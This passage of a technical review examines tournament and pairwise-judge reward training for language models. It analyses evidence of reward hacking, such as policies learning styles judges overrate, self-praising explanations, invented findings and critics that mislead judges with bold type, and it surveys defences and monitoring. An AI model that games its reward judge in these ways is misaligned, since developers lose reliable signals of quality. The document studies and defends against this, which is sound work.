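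| A verifier with known answers | Wrong answers that look right | Quality on tasks without a right answer |
| People who don't know which model wrote what | Flaws that readers notice | Errors that readers miss |

New prompts alone are a weak test of whether a policy has improved. The policy that Choi and colleagues trained on ranks received higher rewards than one trained with ordinary GRPO on both training and validation prompts, but the same reward model scored the responses to both sets.

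If a tournament-trained model beats its own starting point, training has worked, but only a comparison with pointwise training can show that the tournament helped.

### Tests that include the training judge

On the travel benchmark from *ArenaRL*, the policy trained with seeded knockouts and groups of 16 won 41.8% of its comparisons with the reference plans. GRPO with pointwise scores left the win rate at 16.4%, its level before reinforcement learning. GSPO, a related algorithm, reached 17.2% with the same kind of scores. Zhang and colleagues averaged the win rates from two evaluators, Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet. Qwen3-Max was also the training judge.

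The average doesn't show whether Claude judged the trained model's plans to be better than the starting model's. If both evaluators gave the starting model 16.4% and Claude gave the trained model the same, 67.2% from Qwen3-Max would still produce the average of 41.8%. Such a split is unlikely, but only separate figures for the two evaluators could rule it out.

On research tasks, the tournament-trained agent won 64.3% of comparisons, averaged over both evaluators and counting only valid reports. Claude must therefore have preferred its report at least 28.6% of the time, even if Qwen3-Max preferred it every time. The starting model averaged 16.7% over both evaluators, and the two pointwise methods averaged 25.2% each.

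Those pointwise figures come from very few reports. The benchmark has 100 questions, and the agent trained with GRPO gave valid answers to only 17. With two evaluators judging each answer, there are 34 verdicts per criterion, so one verdict changes a criterion's score by about 3 points. The 17 questions may also have been easier than the rest. If a missing report counts as a loss and ties are ignored, the win rates become about 64% for the tournament-trained agent, 4% for the GRPO agent and 5% for the starting model.

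The evaluators graded each agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its answer. In training, only the tournament judge had read the reasoning and tool calls, so only the tournament-trained agent had received feedback on them.

This probably doesn't explain the whole gap on research tasks, where the evaluators scored seven criteria separately. The tournament led GRPO by 42 points on each of the two criteria that concern the agent's process, its research plan and its use of tools. It led by 31 to 50 points on the five that mainly concern the report, with the largest lead in clarity. But feedback on the process may have improved the reports indirectly, and a fair comparison would need a pointwise judge that read the same material.

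Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to write and tested it on three public benchmarks where language models score the texts. It averaged 80.3, compared with 73.6 after GRPO with pointwise scores and 72.2 before reinforcement learning. It beat GRPO by 6.5 to 8.9 points on nine of the ten parts. On the tenth, open-ended question answering, both scored 79.1.

Zhang and colleagues explain the exception by saying that such questions depend on the model's existing knowledge. That is plausible, but the pattern would look much the same if the policy had mainly learned a style that language models rate highly, since style helps less when an answer has to contain particular facts.

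### What agreement with people can show

Zhang and colleagues also found that their evaluators agreed with human verdicts 73.9% of the time, and they infer from this that the gains don't simply come from overfitting to the training judge. The agreement rate is decent evidence that the evaluators are competent in general, but the inference doesn't follow from it.

An overall agreement rate doesn't show which way the disagreements went. Suppose the 73.9% agreement rate applied to the trained travel planner's plans and there were no ties. People and evaluators would then disagree on 26.1% of comparisons. If the evaluators favoured the trained model in all of these, people would prefer it only 15.7% of the time (41.8 − 26.1), slightly less than the 16.4% that the evaluators gave the starting model. If the evaluators favoured it in two thirds of them, people would prefer it 33.1% of the time,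 and most of the improvement would be real.

Some agreement also arises by chance. If people and evaluators each independently preferred the reference plan 70% of the time, they would still agree on 58% of comparisons.

A better check would measure the evaluators' agreement with people separately for plans the model wrote before and after training. If they agreed on 74% of the starting model's plans but only 60% of the trained model's, training would have moved the model towards plans that the evaluators misjudge.

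Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show that accuracy on a fixed set of texts can be a poor predictor of what happens in training. They trained Qwen3 models to write stories and had other Qwen3 models compare the stories two at a time. They used online Direct Preference Optimization, not a tournament. This algorithm makes the preferred story in each new pair more likely relative to the other. A 32-billion-parameter evaluator, trained with votes on Reddit stories, then rated the policies. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but Raychev and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish its reliability on the stories a policy writes later.

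One comparison used a judge with 4 billion parameters that reasoned before answering. Training raised the judge's agreement with the evaluator from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy that learned from the untrained judge was at 542.

Judges that reasoned first were also more accurate, at every size, than judges that answered immediately. Yet the immediate judges produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the differences. The ranking of training methods can also depend on which model does the scoring, and the results were inconclusive when Raychev and colleagues used a different model to evaluate some of the policies.

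### An unseen judge

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Qwen2.5-72B supplied both the rewards and the main scores. Yang and colleagues then used a newer model, Qwen3-30B, to score the research agents trained for 600 steps. The table gives both sets of scores for tournaments with two reports per match. Some pointwise methods used one overall score, and others used a score for each rubric item. Dr. GRPO is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and GDPO normalises each item's score separately.

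| Training reward | Training judge | Unseen judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.13 | 14.12 |
| Pointwise, overall score, GRPO | 38.60 | 30.45 |
| Pointwise, overall score, Dr. GRPO | 35.95 | 28.13 |
| Pointwise, score per item, GRPO | 42.79 | 24.22 |
| Pointwise, score per item, Dr. GRPO | 36.97 | 30.02 |
| Pointwise, score per item, GDPO | 40.61 | 33.53 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 35.50 |
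| One tournament | 42.40 | 38.64 |
| Two tournaments | 51.01 | 42.02 |
| Three tournaments | 52.28 | 38.71 |
| Four tournaments | 46.33 | 43.06 |

The best tournament setting leads the best pointwise method by 9.5 points whichever judge does the scoring. If the lead had come from quirks of the training judge, it should have shrunk when another model scored the outputs.

GRPO with a score per item was the best pointwise method according to the training judge but the worst according to the unseen one. The policy had probably learned, in part, what Qwen2.5-72B rewards on individual rubric items. It still scored above the starting model under the unseen judge, so some of its improvement carried over.

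The ranking of the tournament settings also differed between the judges. Three tournaments per prompt ranked first with the training judge but tied with a single tournament under the unseen judge, while four ranked third with the training judge and first with the unseen one. A developer who relied on the training judge would have chosen three tournaments, which scored more than four points below the best setting under the unseen judge.

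Each row of the table reports one training run, so any single difference between two rows could be luck, but the overall pattern is less likely to be. With the unseen judge, all five policies trained on comparisons score higher than all five trained on pointwise scores. If the kind of reward made no difference, the chance of that result would be 1 in 252. The evidence that knockouts beat comparing all pairs is much weaker, because there is only one all-pairs run. It scored lowest of the five policies trained on comparisons, which would happen by chance one time in five.

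Both judges and the policy belong to the Qwen family. The test rules out exploits that work only on Qwen2.5-72B, but it can't detect preferences the family shares. Using a judge from another developer would make the test stronger but not conclusive, since policies trained against Qwen judges have also misled GPT-4.1.

The unseen judge scored only the models from step 600. Training continued to step 1,100 and beyond, and the training judge gave its highest scores, about 55, in that later period. Exploitation tends to grow with training, so the unseen judge did not score the models most likely to show it.

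The benchmark scores also cover only readability, instruction-following, comprehensiveness and insight, and none of these measures whether the report's claims are true. A well-organised report with invented findings could do well on all four. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that tournament rewards don't identify specific factual errors or missing evidence.

Tournaments also led in two further experiments with other models. A policy with 3 billion parameters scored 48.9 with tournaments and 41.7 with the better of two pointwise methods. When Qwen3-30B was the training judge for the original policy, the corresponding scores were 55.8 and 47.7. In both experiments, the judge that supplied the rewards also scored the results, so the experiments show that the method works with other models but don't test whether the policy exploited the judge.

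On HealthBench-Professional, a set of medical questions, the gains were much smaller. The starting model scored 47.3, the best pointwise method 50.6, all pairs 51.7 and the best tournament setting 52.5. The four tournament settings averaged 51.6, so on average they did no better than comparing all pairs. The five comparison-based policies again scored higher than the five pointwise ones, but these are the same trained models as before, so this isn't a separate trial.

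The test covered a new subject, but the training judge may have graded it. Yang and colleagues say the conditions were the same as in their main experiment, in which the training judge did the scoring. The results are consistent with this, since GRPO with a score per item was the best pointwise method here and under the training judge, but not under the unseen judge.

### Images

For images, *Pref-GRPO* includes tests that differ more from the training judge. In the main one, UniGenBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image meets specific requirements in the prompt, such as the number of objects. The largest gains over pointwise training were in legible text (from 34.4 to 47.1) and logical reasoning (from 32.1 to 44.1).

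Five people checked the evaluator, Gemini, on 400 cases. Gemini agreed with the majority 83% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 92% of the time. The cases came from models of varying strength, so this check has the same limitation as the one in *ArenaRL*. It doesn't show that Gemini is equally reliable on images from the trained model.

Two older benchmarks, GenEval and T2I-CompBench, rely on object detectors and on models that measure how well an image matches a text. The GenEval score rose from 62.9 before training to 67.3 with pointwise scores and 70.5 with pairwise comparisons. The T2I-CompBench score rose from 48.2 to 50.2 and 51.9. On GenEval, pairwise training did better than pointwise training at putting objects in the right position (26.0 against 21.3) and giving each object the right colour (57.3 against 49.5). These are concrete requirements, and a picture's general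 appeal doesn't affect a detector's result, though it might affect a judge's.

Image quality is harder to test. *Pref-GRPO* uses three quality metrics that supplied no reward, shown in the last three columns of the table.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
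| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pairwise training scores highest on all three quality metrics, but a high score doesn't show that a model is free of the faults pairwise training was meant to prevent. Training on scores from HPSv2, a pointwise reward model, produced badly oversaturated images, and training on scores from UnifiedReward, another pointwise model, made them unnaturally dark. Both trained models still score above the starting model on all three metrics. UniGenBench and GenEval scores reflect the damage from HPSv2, but not the darkening from UnifiedReward.

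The fourth row is the most important because it differs from the row above only in how the scores are converted. *Pref-GRPO* concludes from this experiment that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor, but its evidence for less darkening is a set of example pictures. The measured gains in the table are small.

An easy way to check whether the drift toward darkness had stopped or only slowed would be to plot the average brightness of images for a fixed set of prompts over training. There is reason to expect that it only slowed, because the darker of two images still wins if UnifiedReward scores it higher. The pictures might also look better only because the policy had moved less by that stage. Comparing the two policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model would test this.

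### Verifiers

*Reasoning Arena* provides the strongest evidence that tournament training can improve a model's abilities, because a confident tone doesn't affect a verifier's score. Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science, then tested it on problems with known answers. Three of the six systems use the judge only when the verifier gives a whole group the same reward, an approach labeled "routing" in the table.

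| Training reward | Competition mathematics, four benchmarks | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 44.1 | 54.8 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| Pointwise judge only | 44.0 | 56.9 | 50.7 | 47.3 |
| Tournaments only | 49.9 | 59.6 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Verifier with routed pointwise judge | 50.2 | 58.5 | 48.5 | 51.3 |
| Verifier with routed tournaments, all pairs | 52.4 | 59.5 | 51.6 | 53.5 |
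| Verifier with routed tournaments, live matching | 52.7 | 60.5 | 52.2 | 53.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding a judge in the groups where the verifier gives no signal. A routed pointwise judge raises the average from 46.3 to 51.3, and replacing its scores with tournaments adds another 2.2 points. Some of that further gain may be due to the pointwise judge's coarse scale.

Without routing, models trained with tournament rewards score 4.3 points higher on average than those trained with pointwise scores, mainly because they do better in mathematics. On code, which Zhou and colleagues had removed from the training data, the two perform almost equally, and both beat models trained with the verifier alone.

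Some of the benchmarks are small: each year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Comparing all pairs scores 3.1 points higher than live matching on the 2025 problems and 4.4 points lower on the 2026 ones, which gives an idea of the noise. Differences of a point or two between systems mean little, but the gap of more than 7 points between routed tournaments and the verifier alone is fairly convincing, since both tournament versions beat the verifier alone on every benchmark.

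It is less clear how far this result applies to open-ended tasks. The judge in *Reasoning Arena* was given the correct answer to each problem, and in the routed systems the verifier still set the rewards for every group that contained both right and wrong solutions. A policy therefore had little to gain from a convincing wrong answer. A judge of short stories has no answer key, so the policy can be rewarded for anything the judge wrongly rates highly. The gain that Wu and colleagues measured on software repairs also came from a system in which test results outweighed the judge.

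In *ArenaRL*, tournament training raised the accuracy of place searches from 75% to 83% on data from Amap, Alibaba's map service. These searches have explicit criteria, so their accuracy depends much less on a judge's taste than scores on the travel benchmark do. On vaguer requests, such as a quiet bar with a river view for a date, the service's "core business metric" rose from 69% to 80%, but Zhang and colleagues don't say what it measures. They compare both results with a baseline model, not with pointwise training, so the figures are evidence that training helped but can't show that the tournament was responsible.

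### Simple counts

Some exploits are specific enough for a program to count. For example, models trained on writing often add long explanations of how well their text meets the user's request, even when it doesn't. Jia and colleagues measured these explanations in *Writing-Zero* without using a judge. Compared with a policy trained on pointwise scores, their policy wrote answers that were 31% shorter on average and self-explanations that were 86% shorter.

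The count shows that the policy avoided one known exploit, but it doesn't measure how good the writing is. It also doesn't separate the effect of comparing answers from the effect of the judge's training. Jia and colleagues trained their pairwise judge specifically on writing, and a pointwise judge with the same training might also have learned to mark down self-praise.

Another simple count is the share of valid research reports in *ArenaRL*, which rose from 32% to 99%. This is among the clearest improvements in any of these experiments, because an agent either delivers an answer or runs out of space before finishing. The increase is good evidence that the trained agent is more useful. But it is weak evidence that a judge's comparisons are the best way to achieve this, because a program could have rewarded finished reports directly, without a tournament.

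### Blind comparisons by people

Few studies have run blind human comparisons of tournament-trained and pointwise-trained models. People preferred the outputs of *Tournament Style RL* in blind comparisons, but that method compares answers with fixed references, so the result doesn't directly cover tournaments within a group. The human raters in *Writing-Zero* compared answers from pairwise-trained and pointwise-trained models, but rated most pairs as equal.

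A small test can be useful. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes one with 150 prompts, although nothing indicates that the model was trained with a tournament. People compared one unlabeled answer from the starting model with one from the trained model, and could declare a tie. The majority preferred the trained model on 76 prompts and the starting model on 13, and called the other 61 a tie. A result of 76 to 13 is very unlikely to be chance.

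Four language models, GPT, Claude, GLM and Qwen3.5, judged the same pairs in both orders and declared fewer ties than the people did. This matters for any benchmark that leaves ties out of its win rate, as *ArenaRL* does. The trained model's win rate in the human verdicts is 85% without ties and 71% if each tie counts as half a win. A judge that rarely declares ties will record a win or a loss for many pairs that people can't separate, and most of these will be wins if the judge consistently prefers the trained model's style.

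## Ways to limit exploitation of the judge

Researchers have tested only two of the methods below with a pairwise judge, and both rely on a verifier. They tested the others with pointwise scores or programs, so we can only infer their value for tournaments.

### Letting the verifier decide first

Zhou and colleagues call the judge only when the verifier gives all eight solutions the same result, so the judge never compares a right solution with a wrong one. Even if all the judge's verdicts were mistaken, a wrong solution could not get a higher reward than a right one in the same group.

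The judge can still reinforce bad habits. When all eight solutions are wrong, the tournament rewards some of them anyway. If the verdicts are consistent, the winner gets an advantage of 1.53, more than the 1.00 that each correct solution gets in an evenly split group. In the quiz example, training would make the policy more likely to extend a rule from a few small cases without proving it. The verifier will penalise this habit if it spreads to problems that the policy sometimes solves, but only the judge can correct it on problems that the policy never solves.

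Groups of this kind are most common early in training. Later, more groups are entirely correct, and the judge mainly affects how the policy presents its reasoning. In one such group, two solutions reached the answer 9 by almost the same argument, and the judge preferred the one that stated a condition more explicitly. The choice was reasonable, but the tournament reward gives such a small difference as much weight as a large one.

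Behavioral Self-Rewarding, Wu and colleagues' method for training software agents, also keeps the rewards of failed attempts below those of successful ones, by capping them at 0.15. Their main experiments don't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the cap still limits a failure's advantage when every attempt fails. The best of eight failures then gets an advantage of at most 0.17, compared with 0.57 for each success in a group with equal numbers of successes and failures.

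Training can also make a failed attempt slightly more likely in a group with both successes and failures. If only one of eight attempts passes, the best failure can have an advantage of 0.03, compared with 1 for the success. If two or more pass, every failure has a negative advantage.

The judge sees a correct patch and the agent's actions but not the agent's private reasoning, so the agent has less room to sway the judge with persuasive explanations. The judge also sees statistics such as the number of commands the agent ran after its last edit. An agent could exploit these by running pointless commands, but there is little sign that this happened. The rate of testing after an edit rose only from 30.1% to 31.1%.

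Most of the benefit came from comparing failures, where the tests give no guidance. After 270 training steps, the agent's success rate was 31.0% with the tests alone, 33.2% with comparisons among failures, 32.0% with comparisons among successes and 33.1% with both. Comparing successes slightly reduced the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in three tries. The comparisons made training take about 20% longer, but extra training doesn't seem to explain the gain, since the agent trained with the tests alone reached only 32.1% after 400 steps.

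Both methods depend on the verifier being right. If a faulty patch passes a weak set of tests, the software treats it as a success, and the judge can't change that result.

### Giving the judge better information

A second model can help the judge find mistakes when no program can check the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a policy on competition mathematics while another model, the critic, argued that each solution was wrong. The judge read the exchange and decided whether the solution was correct, and this decision set the reward. The method relies on real mistakes being easier to argue for than invented ones. After training, the developer uses only the policy's first answer, so it is acceptable for the critic to exaggerate or even lie as long as the policy learns to write correct solutions.

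When the judge read the solutions without a critic, the rewards it gave kept rising, while the policy's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With the critic, accuracy rose to a higher level and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak accuracy with the judge alone and the peak with known answers. For example, if those two peaks were 60% and 80%, debate would reach 69%.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge, using bold type and capital letters and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary experiments that did not limit the length of the critic's visible objections. The prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* limits each response to 150 words, not counting hidden reasoning. Such a limit may also prevent the critic from properly explaining a subtle mistake.

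In these experiments, the judge evaluated one answer at a time. In a tournament, the critic could write one objection to each answer, and the judge could read both objections in every match. A group of eight answers would need only eight objections, which could be reused in all 28 matches. Exaggeration might do less harm if it affected both answers equally, but the critic would still have an incentive to mislead the judge.

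Checking the objections reduces that incentive. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to name one likely flaw in an answer, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that makes a program fail. An outside validator then checks whether the flaw is real. If it is, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the policy receives 0. Otherwise, the critic receives 0 and the policy receives 1.

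One check can be enough because an answer a is fully correct only if

min_c R(a, c) = 1

where R(a, c) is 1 if the answer passes check c and 0 if it fails. A perfect critic would always find a failing check if there was one, so the validator would not need to run the rest. A real critic misses some flaws, and the policy gets the same reward for an answer with one confirmed flaw as for an answer with many.

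The largest experiment on biographies used an 8-billion-parameter model and FactScore, which measures the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The score rose from 0.653 to 0.889, compared with 0.867 for a method that checked every claim and 0.723 for a pointwise reward model. Training took about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000. However, FactScore was also the validator during training, so the test used the same standard of truth on new people.

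The critic has to keep learning along with the policy. In a programming experiment, the share of a fixed critic's proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. A policy trained against the fixed critic solved 92.1% of the problems in a standard benchmark, compared with 93.3% for one trained against the learning critic. The validator matters even more, since replacing its verdicts with random ones in the biography task left the policy slightly less accurate than before training.

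The same approach could improve a tournament by checking the facts a judge relies on. If the judge prefers one Lisbon itinerary because the other sends the traveller to a closed museum, a program could look up the opening hours before the verdict counts. The method would protect only the factual part of a comparison, since no validator can confirm that a story has a dull ending.

### Penalising exploits as they appear

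Another approach keeps the original reward but subtracts a penalty when a policy starts to exploit it. In Dynalize, the method of Baldo and colleagues, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores every five training steps and describes any new undesirable habits that the reward model seems to reward. A smaller model then checks every answer for these habits, and each one it finds lowers the answer's reward by 0.5. Dynalize removes descriptions that no longer match any answers.

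Baldo and colleagues tested these penalties on counselling replies and short stories, using reward models that score each answer alone. With the reward model only, the benchmark score for counselling peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 near the end of training. With the penalties, those figures were 3.92 and 3.84. For stories, they were 58.9 and 56.0 without the penalties, and 62.1 and 60.8 with them.

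GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also scored the counselling benchmark, so it might have favoured the policy trained with those penalties. But the result was about the same when Kimi-K3 scored the benchmark instead. Near the end of training, the policy with penalties averaged 4.05 and the policy without them averaged 3.59.

Fixing the reward model worked less well. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons that penalized the exploits they had found, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the new policy's exploits differed from the old ones.

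To use the method with a tournament, a developer would have to choose the penalty's size again. In a group of eight, subtracting 0.5 from an answer's win rate would cancel three and a half wins. The developer also has to apply the penalty before every answer shows the habit, because a penalty that the whole group shares has no effect. A sample of 32 answers would include a habit at least twice about 84% of the time if it occurs in 10% of answers, but only 4% of the time if it occurs in 1%. Frequent sampling is therefore likely to catch a habit while it is still spreading, but not when it first appears.

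### Reducing the weight of doubtful scores

The STAR-GRPO method of Tian and colleagues doesn't need a description of the exploit. It reduces an answer's influence if the training judge scores it much higher than a second judge does. In an experiment on medical questions, with scores from 0 to 1, the weight was

w = exp(−2 × max(0, D/0.1 − 1.645))

where D is the training judge's score minus the second judge's. An answer keeps its full weight up to a gap of about 0.16. At a gap of 0.2, its weight is 0.49, and at 0.3 it is 0.07. If the second judge gives the higher score, nothing changes.

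GPT-4o-mini gave the training scores using a rubric, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the second assessment without one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, scored the results. It gave an average score of 0.271 to the policy trained with ordinary GRPO and 0.317 to the one trained with the reduced weights, although GPT-4o-mini scored the first policy slightly higher. The share of criteria credited by GPT-4o-mini but not by Claude fell from 24.6% with ordinary GRPO to 22.0% with the reduced weights, so most of the undeserved credit remained.

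Tian and colleagues prove that comparing two assessments can't detect a flaw that raises both by the same amount. In a tournament, comparing a judge's verdicts on each pair in both orders would therefore miss consistent errors. If the judge prefers an answer with invented tram times in both orders, the verdicts will agree and the answer will keep its full weight. A second judge from another developer would be a better check. The software could calculate a win rate from each judge and use the difference as D, though the weights would need a new scale.

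### Making the judge's reward conditional

If developers add a tournament reward to a more reliable one, the policy may pursue whichever is easier to earn. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied this using programs to compute both rewards. In one experiment, a model earned one reward for solving a math problem correctly and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. When they averaged the two rewards, the model learned to give very short guesses.

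A remedy called Trust-Anchored Gating counts the reward for brevity only if the answer has earned the reward for correctness. By default, an incorrect answer gets 0, a correct but long one gets 0.5, and a correct and short one gets 1. The table shows the results for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training reward | Solved, 1.7B | Tokens, 1.7B | Solved, 4B | Tokens, 4B |
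|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 63.4% | 310 |
| Average of correctness and brevity | 13.8% | 9 | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 20.2% | 40 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 45.3% | 220 | 58.1% | 175 |

Giving brevity a small weight did not prevent the collapse. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards are 0 for long answers and 0.1 for short ones. If half the answers are short, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of 1, as it would with a weight of 0.9.

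A win rate could cause the same problem, since some answers win even when the whole group is wrong. Under Trust-Anchored Gating, a travel plan that breaks the budget would get 0, and one that keeps to it would get (1 + w)/2, where w is its win rate. The policy would learn nothing from groups in which every plan fails. That makes the method safer than Zhou and colleagues' routing, but it loses the signal that their tournaments recover from those groups. When every plan in a group keeps to the budget, the tournament alone determines the advantages, so the gate does not protect against exploits.

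To choose which reward to trust, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and pick the one that changes the model least, measured by KL divergence. This method chose the correctness reward in every setting they tested. But a judge that slightly favors invented details might also change the model only slowly, and they acknowledge that a small change doesn't prove a reward is sound.

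Adding up the results of several checks can hide a persistent failure. In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small policy for the share of 60 inputs that its programs handled correctly. In one version of the task, its programs handled 98% of the inputs on average, but the policy had only a 0.03% chance of writing a program that handled the number 33.

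One method ranks an answer above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. For example, an itinerary that stays within budget and avoids closed museums beats one that only stays within budget. If a third itinerary fails both checks but is the only one with step-free access throughout, it can't be ranked against either. Training makes these rankings more likely and doesn't impose an order on the remaining pairs.

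On a set of short Python problems, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way passed all the tests on 44.7% of problems. GRPO reached 42.5% with a reward based on the share of tests passed and 41.5% with a reward only for complete success. But when Yamashita and colleagues used the same rankings in GRPO's update, the model reached only 40.5%, so a tournament system based on GRPO might not benefit without a new training objective. Groups in which no answer clearly beats another provide no training signal.

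Several judges could replace the programs, with an answer winning only if every judge preferred it. This would prevent an answer from winning by exploiting one judge's quirks, but not by exploiting a weakness that all the judges share, like the one in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*.

### Monitoring a training run

The average win rate within a group stays at one half, so developers need another way to track progress. The simplest is to save earlier versions of the policy and have the current one compete against them on prompts outside the training data. The comparison should include the starting model as well as recent versions, because if the judge's preferences form cycles, each new version might beat the last without being better than the first.

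A judge not used in training should also evaluate these matches. In the counselling experiments without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while scores from three different evaluators fell from their peaks: from 3.69 to 3.39 with GLM 5.2, from 3.85 to 3.59 with Kimi-K3 and from 3.90 to 3.40 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The level of agreement between judges is harder to interpret. Every ten training steps, Wu and colleagues had a second judge, Kimi K2.5, repeat 200 of their software agent's comparisons. Agreement was generally about 0.6 to 0.7 in macro F1, which gives equal weight to each possible verdict and has a maximum of 1. If the measure covers only the choice of winner, guessing would score about 0.5, so the judges did not agree very closely. Later in training, agreement fell somewhat, but the agent kept improving on tasks with known results. A fall in agreement is therefore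 a reason to inspect the answers, but not enough reason to stop training.

Measures of length and style can reveal a habit that looks harmless in any single answer. When Baldo and colleagues trained with the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story ended up containing "galactic", whatever the prompt. Developers can track the most common openings, phrases and formats on a fixed set of prompts without knowing which habit to look for. They should also check the policy's written reasoning, because some patterns appeared there too.

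A single measure can be misleading. In the biography experiments from *RLAC*, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a fixed critic had a higher share of correct claims than one trained against a learning critic (82.5% versus 81.7%). But it did so by writing less, averaging 17.8 correct claims per biography, compared with 21.6 for the other policy and 19.6 before training.

Developers who track the KL divergence from the starting model also need to measure quality. Wu and colleagues found that the divergence rose during training with *RLAC* as factual accuracy improved. With a fixed reward model, it rose without a matching gain in accuracy, which they interpret as reward hacking.

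People should compare a sample of answers from the current policy and an earlier version without knowing which is which. Some prompts should be ones on which the model judges disagree, since a mistake is more likely there, and others should be chosen at random, because the judges can agree and all be wrong. Several people should rate each pair, especially on specialist subjects. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly with one another when they rated models' answers using a shared rubric.

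A developer could combine these checks in a stopping rule set before training. For example, two judges not used in training, each from a different developer, could compare the current policy with the best earlier version every 50 steps, using 400 new prompts each time. Training would stop if the current policy's combined win rate fell below 45% in two consecutive checks, or if people clearly preferred the earlier version. The developer would then go back to the earlier version.

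The rule requires two consecutive poor results because training scores can fall and recover. If the versions were equally good and each prompt produced one independent win or loss, a single check would come out below 45% about 2% of the time. Over 20 checks, more than a third of runs would have at least one such result, but only about 1% would have two in a row.

The training judge's verdicts on the same answers help identify the cause. If the training judge prefers the current policy and the unseen judges prefer the earlier version, the policy has probably learned to exploit the training judge. If all the judges prefer the earlier version, unstable training is more likely. The final choice of version shouldn't rest on the unseen judges alone, because repeatedly choosing the version they prefer also favours answers that exploit their weaknesses.

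Stopping training early limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the judge. In the counselling experiment, stopping at the peak would have left the policy trained without penalties with a score of 3.69 instead of 3.39. The policy trained with penalties still averaged 3.84 near the end of its run.
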